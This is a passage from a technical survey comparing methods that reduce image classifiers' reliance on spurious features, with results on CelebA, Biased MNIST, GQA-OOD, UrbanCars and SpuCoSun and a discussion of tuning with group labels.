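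Yunis's own method forces the network away from what it has already learned. After a round of ordinary training, it takes the three strongest singular directions on the input side of each weight matrix and stores them as the columns of a matrix $V$. A new network then starts from scratch, and every gradient loses its component along these directions:

$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

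Each round adds three more directions to the list. On the joined images, a four-layer network in the first round misclassified nearly every image when Yunis swapped the digits between the classes, and nothing changed when he swapped the vehicles. In late rounds, swapping the digits caused errors on fewer than half of the images, while swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60%. Treating each gradient as one long vector instead of a matrix did not produce this change.

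The method favours new features, whether or not they are core features. Validation error rose in the later rounds because the networks could not use the easy digits, which were good predictors in this dataset. The networks' middle layers also improved less than their outputs suggest. A linear classifier could identify the vehicle from these layers with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% (± 3.9 points) in late ones.

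The advantage disappeared at a larger scale. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet photographs and tested their combined features on CIFAR-100. Networks trained with projected gradients scored 30.4%, and ordinary networks with different random starting points scored 29.8%. Yunis suspects that the projected networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. Penalising successive networks for representing the same images similarly worked better, reaching 35.7%, but it did not improve language models.

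## How much do the methods help the rarest group in CelebA?

After standard training, networks usually recognise fewer than half of the blond men in CelebA's test set as blond. Three teams compared how far the methods raise that share. Pezeshki et al. and Liu et al. trained ResNet-50 and chose their settings by worst-group accuracy. Shrestha et al. trained the smaller ResNet-18, ran each method once and chose their settings by unbiased accuracy.

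| Worst-group accuracy | Pezeshki and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.35% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Learning from failure | – | 77.2% | 46.1% |
| Just Train Twice | – | 81.1% | – |
| Spectral decoupling | 83.24% | – | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.78% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Spectral decoupling closes about 90% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO in the first comparison and 82% in the third. Its score is ten points lower in the third comparison than in the first, which may be due to the network, the tuning or chance. Shrestha and colleagues kept the target logits that Pezeshki's team had found for ResNet-50 and tuned only the strength of the penalty. The test set has only about 180 blond men, so sampling error alone is more than three points either way.

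The gain also depends on the baseline. Standard training reached 72.8% in the comparison by Puli and colleagues, and spectral decoupling added less than nine points there instead of 43.

Results for learning from failure vary the most between teams. With the default setting, $q = 0.7$, Shrestha and colleagues got 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on the other three groups. Unbiased accuracy was highest at $q = 0.1$, the setting behind the 46.1% in the table. That value nearly switches the method off, because the biased network then learns almost as it would with ordinary cross-entropy. If the biased network gives an example's correct class a probability of 1%, the example keeps 63% of its gradient, compared with 4% at the default. At $q = 0.1$, the method recognised six more blond men than standard training did, but its unbiased accuracy was lower (77.8% against 80.3%).

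Liu and colleagues also tested CVaR DRO, which reached only 64.4%. Its best setting concentrated on the 0.85% of training examples with the highest current loss. Blond men make up about the same share of the training set, but only 13% of them were among those examples.

### A score in the wrong column

The comparison above leaves out the 81.24% that *Gradient Starvation* lists for learning from failure, which would put the method only two points behind spectral decoupling. That figure is actually the accuracy that Nam and colleagues reported on bias-conflicting examples, with the same standard deviation of 1.38 points.

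That measure is the mean accuracy for blond men and non-blond women. Nam et al. also report unbiased accuracy, so we can calculate the mean for the two bias-aligned groups and bounds on worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Unbiased accuracy | Bias-conflicting groups | Bias-aligned groups (calculated) | Possible worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.25% | 52.52% | 87.98% | 5.0–52.5% |
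| Learning from failure | 84.24% | 81.24% | 87.24% | 62.5–81.2% |
| Group DRO | 85.43% | 83.40% | 87.46% | 66.8–83.4% |

Worst-group accuracy could equal 81.24% only if the network was equally accurate on blond men and non-blond women. If it classified 90% of non-blond women correctly, as in the run by Shrestha and colleagues, its accuracy on blond men would be about 72%.

"Bias-conflicting" probably doesn't mean blond men alone. If it did, the other three groups would average only 76% after standard training, but Shrestha and colleagues measured 93% for those groups with the same kind of network.

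The 77.2% from Liu's team is a better comparison for spectral decoupling's 83.24%, because both results used ResNet-50 and tuning by worst-group accuracy. The gap is then six points, but no team has measured both methods under those conditions.

Nam's team also tried a second CelebA task, recognising heavy makeup, where gender is again the spurious feature. Learning from failure helped less there. It raised accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups (men with heavy makeup and women without it, weighted equally) from 33.75% to 45.48%, while Group DRO reached 50.24%.

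### What the other groups lose

Every method in these comparisons lowers average accuracy. In the results of Pezeshki and colleagues, spectral decoupling lowers it from 94.61% to 91.64% while raising accuracy on blond men by 43 points. Only about 85 in 10,000 photographs show blond men, so across that many photographs the network recognises about 36 more blond men and makes about 330 more mistakes on everybody else, or about nine for each additional blond man recognised.

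The same calculation for the other methods assumes that blond men remain the worst group:

| Method | Source of the scores | Fall in average accuracy | Gain on blond men | Extra mistakes on others per additional blond man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | Pezeshki and colleagues | 3.0 points | 42.9 points | 9 |
| Group DRO | Pezeshki and colleagues | 2.9 points | 47.4 points | 8 |
| Group DRO | Liu and colleagues | 2.7 points | 41.7 points | 9 |
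| Just Train Twice | Liu and colleagues | 7.6 points | 33.9 points | 27 |
| Learning from failure | Liu and colleagues | 10.5 points | 30.0 points | 42 |

By this count, spectral decoupling is about as efficient as Group DRO, while the two methods that emphasise misclassified or high-loss examples make far more mistakes for each correction. Whether nine mistakes per correction is acceptable depends on the network's use. A user who cares about equal treatment might accept that rate, but one who only wants to sort photographs would not.

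Shrestha and colleagues give the accuracy for each group, which shows who bears the cost.

| Method | Blond men | Blond women | Non-blond men | Non-blond women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.8% | 83.3% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| Learning from failure | 46.1% | 80.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 73.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 88.0% |
| Reweighting by group | 77.8% | 95.0% | 89.3% | 87.4% |
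| Group DRO | 80.0% | 92.1% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

Spectral decoupling raises accuracy on both blond groups and lowers it on both non-blond groups. In 10,000 photographs with the same mix of groups as the training set, the network makes about 190 fewer mistakes on blond women but only 26 fewer on blond men. It also mislabels about 350 more non-blond women and 120 more non-blond men as blond. The largest changes in the number of mistakes are on women, although the method is supposed to help blond men.

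Learning from failure, as tuned here, does worse than standard training on three of the four groups. Shrestha and colleagues conclude from such results that the methods shift predictions in favour of some groups at the expense of others and fail to learn the real signal.

### A turn away from gender, or a correction for rare blond hair?

Blond hair is rare in CelebA for both sexes. A network can misclassify blond men because it relies on gender, because it predicts "not blond" too often, or both. Correcting the second problem would raise accuracy on blond men even if the network still relied on gender just as much.

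The CelebA version of spectral decoupling, which has separate settings for each class, is well suited to such a correction. With the values that Pezeshki and colleagues chose, blond examples settle at a logit of about 4.0 and non-blond examples at about −1.55. An image halfway between them has a logit of about 1.2, so the network gives it a 77% probability of being blond. If both classes had the same penalty strength and a target of zero, the halfway point would be a logit of zero and the network would be undecided.

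The group accuracies provide a rough test. The odds of the answer "blond" are the share of a group that the network classifies as blond divided by the share that it doesn't. For blond men, the odds rise from 0.75 with standard training to 2.75 with spectral decoupling, a factor of 3.7. The table shows this factor for each group, calculated from the accuracies that Shrestha and colleagues report.

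| Method | Blond men | Non-blond men | Blond women | Non-blond women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | 3.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Group DRO | 5.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A network that relied less on gender would treat men and women with the same hair more alike, so the odds should rise more for men, whose odds standard training had kept low. Group DRO clearly shows this pattern, but the factors for spectral decoupling are about as large for women as for men.

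Simply making the network more likely to answer "blond" could produce almost the same result. If we took the network from standard training and multiplied its odds of answering "blond" by 4.3 in every group, accuracy would be about 76% on blond men, 96% on blond women, 97% on non-blond men and 84% on non-blond women. The unbiased accuracy would be 88.4%, compared with the 88.6% that Shrestha and colleagues measured for spectral decoupling.

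This calculation is crude, because a lower threshold may not change the odds equally in every group and the data come from one run of each method. It also doesn't apply directly to the ResNet-50 that scored 83.24%, because Pezeshki's team did not publish accuracies for all four groups. Still, it suggests that much of the gain on CelebA comes from correcting for the rarity of blond hair. Pezeshki's team could have measured this by also reporting results for standard training with equal weight on each hair colour, or for the original penalty with one setting. They say only that the version with four settings seemed to work better.

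Other methods also make this correction to some degree, including Just Train Twice, whose error set consists mostly of blond women. Group DRO raises the odds of "blond" in every group, but it also narrows the difference between men and women.

### The best scores of 2026

Methods that use some group labels can now reach about 90% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Jo and colleagues report 90.4% for their optimal-transport method, which uses group labels only for validation images. They list 91.0% for progressive data expansion, which also needs group labels for the training set, and 85.0% for LEIA, a recent method that makes a small correction to a trained network.

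*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses synthetic images and no group labels, and reaches 85.7%. The closest result without group labels comes from MaskTune, which hides the parts of each image that a trained network relies on most and then continues training the network.

| Method | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive data expansion | Training and validation | 91.0% | 92.0% |
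| Optimal transport | Validation | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| SAGE | None | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| LEIA | Validation | 85.0% | 95.2% |
| MaskTune | None | 78.0% | 91.3% |

The 0.6-point gap between the top two methods is about one blond man in the test set, so their order means little. Their averages are barely higher than their worst-group scores, so shifting mistakes from one group to another would help them little. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in CelebA's labels.

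The optimal-transport method corrects for both gender and the rarity of blond hair. On average, a blond man gets 12.7 times the weight of a typical training example, a blond woman 2.4 times, a non-blond woman 0.93 times and a non-blond man 0.35 times. Blond people make up about 15% of the images but receive about 45% of the weight.

LEIA's score is lower, but its average accuracy is slightly higher than the 94.9% that Jo's team lists for standard training. A large gain for the worst group therefore doesn't have to come with the usual loss of average accuracy.

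SAGE takes more work than the other methods:

1. Within each hair class, sort the training images into clusters by their features in CLIP.
2. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, with a new word for each cluster, so that a prompt can request that kind of image.
3. Generate as many synthetic images as there are real ones, with an emphasis on small clusters.
4. Train ResNet-50 on the real and synthetic images together.
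5. Freeze everything except the network's last layer and retrain that layer on 752 more synthetic images, spread equally over the merged clusters.

The clusters separate men from women well, though the method uses no gender labels. Luo and colleagues also tested parts of the procedure separately.

| Images for training the network | Images for retraining the last layer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
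| Real | None | 44.6% |
| Real and ordinary synthetic | None | 44.1% |
| Real and targeted synthetic | None | 49.8% |
| Real | 728 real, equal groups | 62.8% |
| Real | 752 synthetic | 79.5% |
| Real and targeted synthetic | 752 synthetic | 85.7% |

Adding more than 160,000 targeted images to the training set raises the score by only five points. Most of the gain comes from the 752 images used to retrain the last layer. These appear to work much better than real images with group labels, but that comparison uses a simplified form of retraining. The full form, which repeats the sampling and adds a penalty on the weights, reaches 88.3% with real validation images.

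The final step matters a lot in other methods that use synthetic images. ASPIRE, for example, uses a language model to find spurious features in image captions and then generates images without them. It scores 50.5% with standard training and 85.5% when the last layer is trained on a group-balanced set. SAGE replaces that set with synthetic images, so it needs no group labels, but it relies on two large models that had already learned from captioned pictures what men, women and blond hair look like. It also lowers average accuracy from 95.5% to 90.1%, or about 16 extra mistakes on other people for each additional blond man it classifies correctly.

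## What happens when there are several shortcuts at once?

On CelebA, a method has to handle one known spurious feature and four groups. Most photographs contain many features that could correlate with a label, and a network that stops relying on one of them may rely more on the others. Shrestha and colleagues created Biased MNIST in 2021 to test methods on several spurious features at once.

Each image is a three-by-three grid of cells, with a handwritten digit in one cell and distracting shapes in others. The task is to name the digit. Seven other properties of the image are correlated with the digit in training: the colour of the background, the colour and position of the digit, the shape and colour of the distractors, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each property has ten possible values, one for each digit. In training, a property has the value matching the digit 70% of the time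 and one of the other nine values otherwise. In the test set, it has the matching value only 10% of the time, so the properties are no help in predicting the digit.

The properties are reliable together, though none is very reliable alone. Suppose that they vary independently, and that we guess the digit in each image by counting how many of the image's properties usually accompany each digit and choosing the digit with the highest count. This guess would be right for about 98% of the training images, but only 10% of the test images. With six properties instead of seven, it would still be right for about 97% of the training images. A method that makes one property useless therefore does little to make the shortcut less useful during training.

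### Questions with rare answers

The same team also used GQA-OOD, a test in which a network answers questions about photographs. Nobody can list all the spurious features in this test. For example, a network might answer "black" whenever a question asks for the colour of a bag, or infer one object from another that often appears with it.

GQA-OOD divides the questions into kinds, such as questions about the colour of bags, and separates common answers (the head) from rare ones (the tail) within each kind. Write $n_i$ for how often answer $i$ occurs among the questions of one kind, and $\bar{n}$ for the average over all their answers. Answer $i$ belongs to the tail if

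$$n_i \le (1+\beta)\,\bar{n}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the tail larger. Suppose 100 questions about bags have the answers black (50), brown (22), red (16), blue (8) and green (4). The average count is 20 per answer. At the usual setting, $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 24, and every answer except black is in the tail. At $\beta = -0.5$, the threshold is 10, and only blue and green are in the tail.

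### Seven methods on the same networks

Shrestha and colleagues compared standard training with seven methods. They used a small four-layer convolutional network for the digits and UpDn, a widely used network for answering questions about images, for GQA-OOD. The seven methods were learning from failure, spectral decoupling and five that need labels for the spurious features: reweighting, Group DRO, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), RUBi and Learning Not to Learn. In this comparison, RUBi's helper network received the labelled feature. Learning Not to Learn trains a network so that a second network cannot recover the labelled feature from the first network's internal activations.

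The table shows unbiased accuracy for Biased MNIST and the mean of head and tail accuracy for GQA-OOD.

| Method | Labels for spurious features | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Learning from failure | No | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 41.3% | 46.9% |
| Reweighting | Yes | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| IRM | Yes | 38.7% | 39.3% |
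| RUBi | Yes | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Learning Not to Learn | Yes | 40.6% | 28.6% |

Learning from failure gains almost 15 points on Biased MNIST. Its biased network can learn any mixture of the seven properties, so the images it gets wrong may be those where the mixture as a whole is misleading. The method makes almost no difference on GQA-OOD.

Spectral decoupling doesn't help on Biased MNIST but improves the score on GQA-OOD by two points. The team used the same settings for every class on these datasets, rather than separate settings as on CelebA, because it was unclear how to choose them for so many classes.

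The scores of the five methods that use labels are averages over several runs with different labels. On Biased MNIST, each run used labels for one of the seven properties, and scores depended heavily on which one. RUBi scored 49.5% with labels for the colour of the distractors, well above standard training, but 24.0% with labels for the colour of the digit. The team had tuned these methods using labels for the shape of the distractors, then kept the same settings for the other properties.

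The GQA-OOD results come from a single run of each method, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. To save time, the team chose the settings for that dataset by training on a tenth of the data. On both datasets, the team also had the advantage of tuning on validation data that weighted rare cases as heavily as the test does.

### Labels for one feature are not enough

To find out which properties a network relied on, Shrestha and colleagues split the test images into two groups for each property. The majority group contains the images where the property has its usual value for the digit, and the minority group contains the rest. A large gap in accuracy between the two groups means the network relies on that property. The table shows these gaps in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies in their paper. For the reweighted network, the only property with labels was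 the shape of the distractors.

| Property | Standard training | Reweighting | Learning from failure | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 31.2 | 33.8 | 15.8 | 31.2 |
| Digit colour | 35.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| Digit position | 6.7 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Distractor shape | 30.0 | 4.4 | 22.2 | 34.2 |
| Distractor colour | 29.5 | 34.8 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| Texture pattern | 30.3 | 36.1 | 21.4 | 33.1 |
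| Texture colour | 25.5 | 33.7 | 20.5 | 32.3 |

Reweighting nearly closed the gap for the labelled property, but the gaps for the five other properties that matter grew. The weights make the shape of the distractors useless for predicting the digit, but the background, colours and texture remain as informative as before, so a network can still reduce its loss by relying on them. Learning from failure, which had no property labels, narrowed all of these gaps, but none by more than about half.

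Reweighting also lowered unbiased accuracy to 21.5%, half of what standard training achieved. In large networks, reweighting normally needs a strong penalty on the weights, but here a very weak penalty worked best. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the settings that gave each method its best accuracy also let the network exploit the remaining properties.

### From two groups to 133,328

To test whether labelling more properties would solve the problem, the team added labels one property at a time until the methods had labels for every spurious feature in the data.

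| Properties labelled | Reweighting | Group DRO | IRM | RUBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 25.2% | 38.3% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 17.4% | 34.3% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 24.9% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 30.1% | 19.9% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 21.9% | 28.4% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 43.2% | 19.7% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 44.0% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 10.0% |

Learning Not to Learn scored 44.1% with one property labelled and about 10% with two or more. RUBi also ended up at 10%, the same as guessing. These scores suggest that training failed completely.

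Reweighting recovered and ended two points above standard training, contrary to the paper's statement that all the methods with labels did worse. Group size probably explains the recovery. With seven labelled properties, each digit has ten million possible groups. If a digit has 6,000 training images, about 490 of them have the usual value for all seven properties. Each group with one unusual value has about 24 images, and each group with two has about one. Roughly two thirds of the images are therefore almost alone in their group and get similar weights, much as in standard training, so the labels do little except reduce the weight of the most typical images.

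On GQA-OOD, the team defined the groups in four ways.

| Groups defined by | Number of groups | Reweighting | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head or tail | 2 | 43.3% | 46.9% | 47.2% |
| Type of answer | 115 | 26.4% | 10.8% | 40.4% |
| Answer | 1,833 | 26.0% | 28.6% | 35.8% |
| Kind of question | 133,328 | 24.2% | 19.4% | 33.8% |

With two groups, Group DRO does as well as spectral decoupling, and IRM does slightly better. Group DRO's average of 26.4% in the main comparison is therefore a poor guide to how it performs with well-chosen groups. However, the labels for head and tail give a method the exact distinction that the test will measure. With more groups, all three methods fall far below standard training, but the number of groups can't be the only reason, because Group DRO does worse with 115 groups than with 133,328.

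Shrestha and colleagues also varied $\beta$ to make the tail smaller or larger, and reported the results only as curves. Across the tail sizes, learning from failure and spectral decoupling performed close to or better than standard training, while the methods that use labels failed when the labels defined many groups.

### Early exits and fewer image regions

The gaps for digit position are small because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, which makes it hard for the network to use position. When the team added layers that give the network the coordinates of each point, the gaps for position rose from 2–9 points to 11–26 points, depending on the method. The design of a network can therefore block a shortcut without any change to the loss.

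In *OccamNets*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) built on this idea by designing networks that use only as many layers and image regions as each example requires. They tested these networks on a harder version of Biased MNIST, with 50,000 training images, each divided into a five-by-five grid of cells. Six properties are correlated with the digit: its size and colour, the pattern and colour of the background texture, and the shape and colour of letters in the other cells. In training, each property has the digit's usual value 95% of the time. If the properties vary independently, only about 110 training images have three or more unusual values, while almost all test images do.

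An OccamNet based on ResNet-18 works as follows:

1. **Exits.** Each of the network's four blocks of layers has an exit that can classify the image. The first exit is used only in training, where its loss favours examples it already finds easy.
2. **Gates.** A gate at each exit estimates the probability $g$ that the exit's answer is correct. The next exit gives each example the weight $1 - g + 0.1$ in its loss. An example counts 1.05 if the gate's estimate is 5% and 0.15 if it is 95%, so later exits concentrate on examples that earlier ones get wrong.
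3. **Regions.** Each exit first makes a separate prediction for every location in the image and then averages these predictions. An extra loss acts on locations that give the correct class a below-average probability, and pushes their predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes.
4. **Answer.** After training, an image leaves the network at the first usable exit whose gate gives at least 50%.

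The third step uses the loss

$$\sum_{l:\; c_y^l < \bar{c}_y} \mathrm{KL}\left(c^l,\, \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\right)$$

where $c^l$ contains the probabilities of the $n$ classes at location $l$, $c_y^l$ is the probability of the correct class there and $\bar{c}_y$ is its average over all locations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from equal probabilities.

The team trained each method five times on an ordinary ResNet-18 and on the OccamNet version. The comparison also adds predictive group invariance, which uses group labels to make the predictions for easy and hard groups within a class more alike.

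| Method | Group labels | ResNet-18 | OccamNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | No | 36.8% | 65.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| Reweighting | Yes | 37.7% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Predictive group invariance | Yes | 48.6% | 69.6% |

The new architecture added 28 points, far more than any of the methods added to the ordinary network. Every method also did better on an OccamNet than on ResNet-18, but adding spectral decoupling to an OccamNet lowered its score by ten points, even though the team had tuned the strength of the penalty on balanced data. The comparison leaves out learning from failure, the best method on the first version of the dataset.

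The gaps for each property help explain where the gain comes from.

| Property | ResNet-18 | OccamNet |
|---|---|---|
| Digit size | 55.9 | 32.9 |
| Digit colour | 46.4 | 34.8 |
| Texture pattern | 43.7 | 18.5 |
| Texture colour | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Letter shape | 11.0 | −0.4 |
| Letter colour | 9.8 | −0.4 |

All six properties are equally reliable in training, but ResNet-18 relies on them to very different degrees. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) similarly reports that when several features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured them in a certain order, with colour ahead of orientation. An OccamNet ignores the letters, which are in other parts of the image, but still relies heavily on the digit's size and colour, presumably because using fewer regions can't separate these properties from the digit itself.

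The team also tested the design with parts removed. Without the loss on regions, accuracy fell to 48.2%. With only a single exit at the end, it fell to 35.9%, about the same as an ordinary network's. The special weights were unnecessary here, since accuracy was 66.3% when every example counted equally.

The robustness apparently comes from training several exits together, not from stopping early. The network classified about 60% of the test images at the first usable exit, but the three usable exits were almost equally accurate when each classified all the images (65.1%, 65.5% and 65.5%), so the network would do just as well if every image went through all the layers.

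The gains were smaller on other data. Accuracy rose from 35.6% to 43.4% on photographs of objects pasted onto misleading backgrounds. It rose only from 51.3% to 52.6% on BAR, a set of action photographs, and that difference is within the variation between runs. An OccamNet was about as accurate as ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet without an added shortcut.

### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

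Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested whether methods merely replace one shortcut with another. In their dataset, UrbanCars, each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object next to them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear equally often with country backgrounds, such as country roads, and with animals, such as cows. Within each class, background and object vary independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images.

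Worst-group accuracy would mainly reflect the cars for which both features are misleading. Li's team therefore measured how far a ResNet-50's accuracy fell below its accuracy on the training mix when the background, the object or both were misleading. They used worst-group accuracy on balanced validation data to decide when to stop training.

| Method | Accuracy on training mix | Loss: background | Loss: object | Loss: both |
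|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Learning from failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, one epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, two epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, labels for background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
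| Group DRO, labels for both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

After standard training, the network classifies cars fairly well when one feature is misleading, because the car itself and the other feature still indicate the right answer. When both features are misleading, it classifies only 28% of the cars correctly, far worse than guessing.

The trade-off is clearest when Group DRO has labels for only one feature. Background labels reduced the network's reliance on the background but more than doubled the loss from a misleading object. Object labels had the reverse effect. Both losses fell only when Group DRO had labels for both features.

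Learning from failure and Just Train Twice have a related problem, because a network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch of standard training, the network's answers matched the background for 82.6% of the validation images and the object for 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A network stopped after one epoch therefore makes most of its errors on cars with a misleading background, and giving those cars extra weight doesn't reduce reliance on objects. After two epochs, its errors are a better guide to which cars have a misleading object. Just Train Twice increased reliance on objects when this network was trained for one epoch, and reliance on backgrounds when it was trained for two.

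Spectral decoupling did not increase either loss, and it halved the loss when both features were misleading. Half of the cars in UrbanCars are urban, so this gain can't come from correcting class imbalance, though much of the gain on CelebA may have. The method also did better here than on Biased MNIST, but the two tests used different networks as well as different data.

Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, had proposed a method for shortcuts that appear at different times. It trains a second network, the discoverer, throughout training. For each class, the discoverer sorts the images into two groups so that the classifier's average probability for the correct class differs as much as possible between them:

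$$L = -\log\left|\bar{P}_{+} - \bar{P}_{-}\right|$$

Suppose the classifier gives the right answer an average probability of 99% for urban cars on urban backgrounds and 60% for urban cars on country backgrounds. Sorting by background gives a loss of 0.94, while a random split gives a much higher loss. The classifier then trains with extra weight on the group where it does worse. Training keeps alternating between the two networks, so the discoverer can find a new shortcut whenever the classifier starts to use one.

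On UrbanCars, the method made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 14.9 points when the background was misleading, 10.5 when the object was, and 69.0 when both were. One reason may be that the extra weight can at most double an image's influence, which does little when images with misleading backgrounds are outnumbered 19 to one.

Li and colleagues propose a method called Last Layer Ensemble, which requires knowing what the shortcuts are but needs no labels for individual images. They create altered training images for each shortcut, for example by swapping backgrounds between urban and country cars. They train a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, on top of the same network. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. The method reduced the losses to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object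 and 5.9 for both. These are excellent results, but the alterations change exactly the two features that the test varies.

### Watermarks and pretrained networks

Li's team also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark in the middle, but the validation photographs of cartons have none. When the team added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network mistook many other objects for cartons. CLIP models were less affected, losing about four or five points overall. But the watermark raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, even without training on ImageNet. The public image collection used to train some of these models also contains cartons with watermarks.

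Pretraining on more data can reduce one weakness and increase another. SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 20 points on drawings and other artistic renditions, while a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet lost 50. But when only its last layer was trained on ImageNet, SWAG lost 10.4 points from changes of background, compared with 5.4 for the other network. When the whole model was trained on ImageNet, it lost only 4.4, so the way a pretrained model is adapted also matters.

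Li and colleagues count any increase as a strengthened shortcut, which makes some of their ImageNet results look worse than they are. With learning from failure, for example, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, a difference of three photographs out of the 50 of cartons in ImageNet's validation set.

### More groups and slower shortcuts

A later comparison on UrbanCars gave less discouraging results. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tuned each method's settings using validation data with group labels. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 56.8%, about twice the accuracy that Li's team had measured on cars with two misleading features. SPARE, which infers the groups from a network's early outputs, reached 80.5%. This is close to the results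 of Group DRO (78.9%) and progressive data expansion (84.3%), which both had labels for all eight groups. SPARE's worst-group accuracy is also too high for it to have reduced reliance on one shortcut by making the network rely heavily on the other.

Across five datasets, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy tended to increase with the number of groups. Averaged over the eight methods other than standard training, the gap was 3 points on CelebA and 7 on Waterbirds, which have four groups each. It was about 13 points on the two datasets with eight groups and 15 on the one with sixteen. The datasets also differ in other ways, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the number of groups.

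The SpuCoSun dataset has two versions, which let researchers control how quickly a network learns the spurious feature. Its images show four types of place, each paired with its own kind of object in 98.5% of the training images. Recreational places, for example, are paired with sports equipment. In one version the equipment is always a golf ball, which a network learns quickly. In the other it may be a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball, which takes longer to learn.

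| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy, fast feature | Worst-group accuracy, slow feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | No | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | No | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 64.7% | 65.5% |

The slower feature harmed standard training less, but Just Train Twice and SPARE had more trouble with it. This was because the network was already learning about the places themselves while it learned the shortcut. EIIL, which also infers groups from an early network, did not lose accuracy on the slower feature.

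## How far do the results depend on tuning and on the choice of benchmark?

Learning from failure, Just Train Twice and similar methods train without group labels, but researchers usually need them to choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and other settings. To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues tuned three methods once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy, which requires labels for gender or background. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set.

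| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three methods scored lower on both datasets when tuned for average accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours standard training, because Liu and colleagues had tuned it for worst-group accuracy. Even so, a researcher without group labels who used one of these methods could easily have made a network less accurate for blond men, a group the methods were meant to help.

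Just Train Twice includes standard training as a special case, so when tuned for worst-group accuracy on a large enough validation set, it should do at least as well as standard training on the worst group. This need not hold when it is tuned for average accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning typically selected a weaker penalty on the network's weights and more epochs of training, both of which make it easier for a large network to memorise rare examples.

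### How few group labels are enough?

Researchers usually reply that labelling a validation set is much cheaper than labelling the training data. In the datasets that Liu and colleagues used, the validation set is between a tenth and half the size of the training set. They also tuned Just Train Twice on random subsets of the validation set.

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
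|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

A twentieth of CelebA's validation set is 993 photographs. If these have the same mix as the training data, only about eight show blond men, so one more error among them changes the measured accuracy for that group by about 12 points. This sample was apparently still enough to reject the bad settings. On Waterbirds, a twentieth of the validation set is about 60 images, and the method lost most of its advantage over standard training when tuned on that few.

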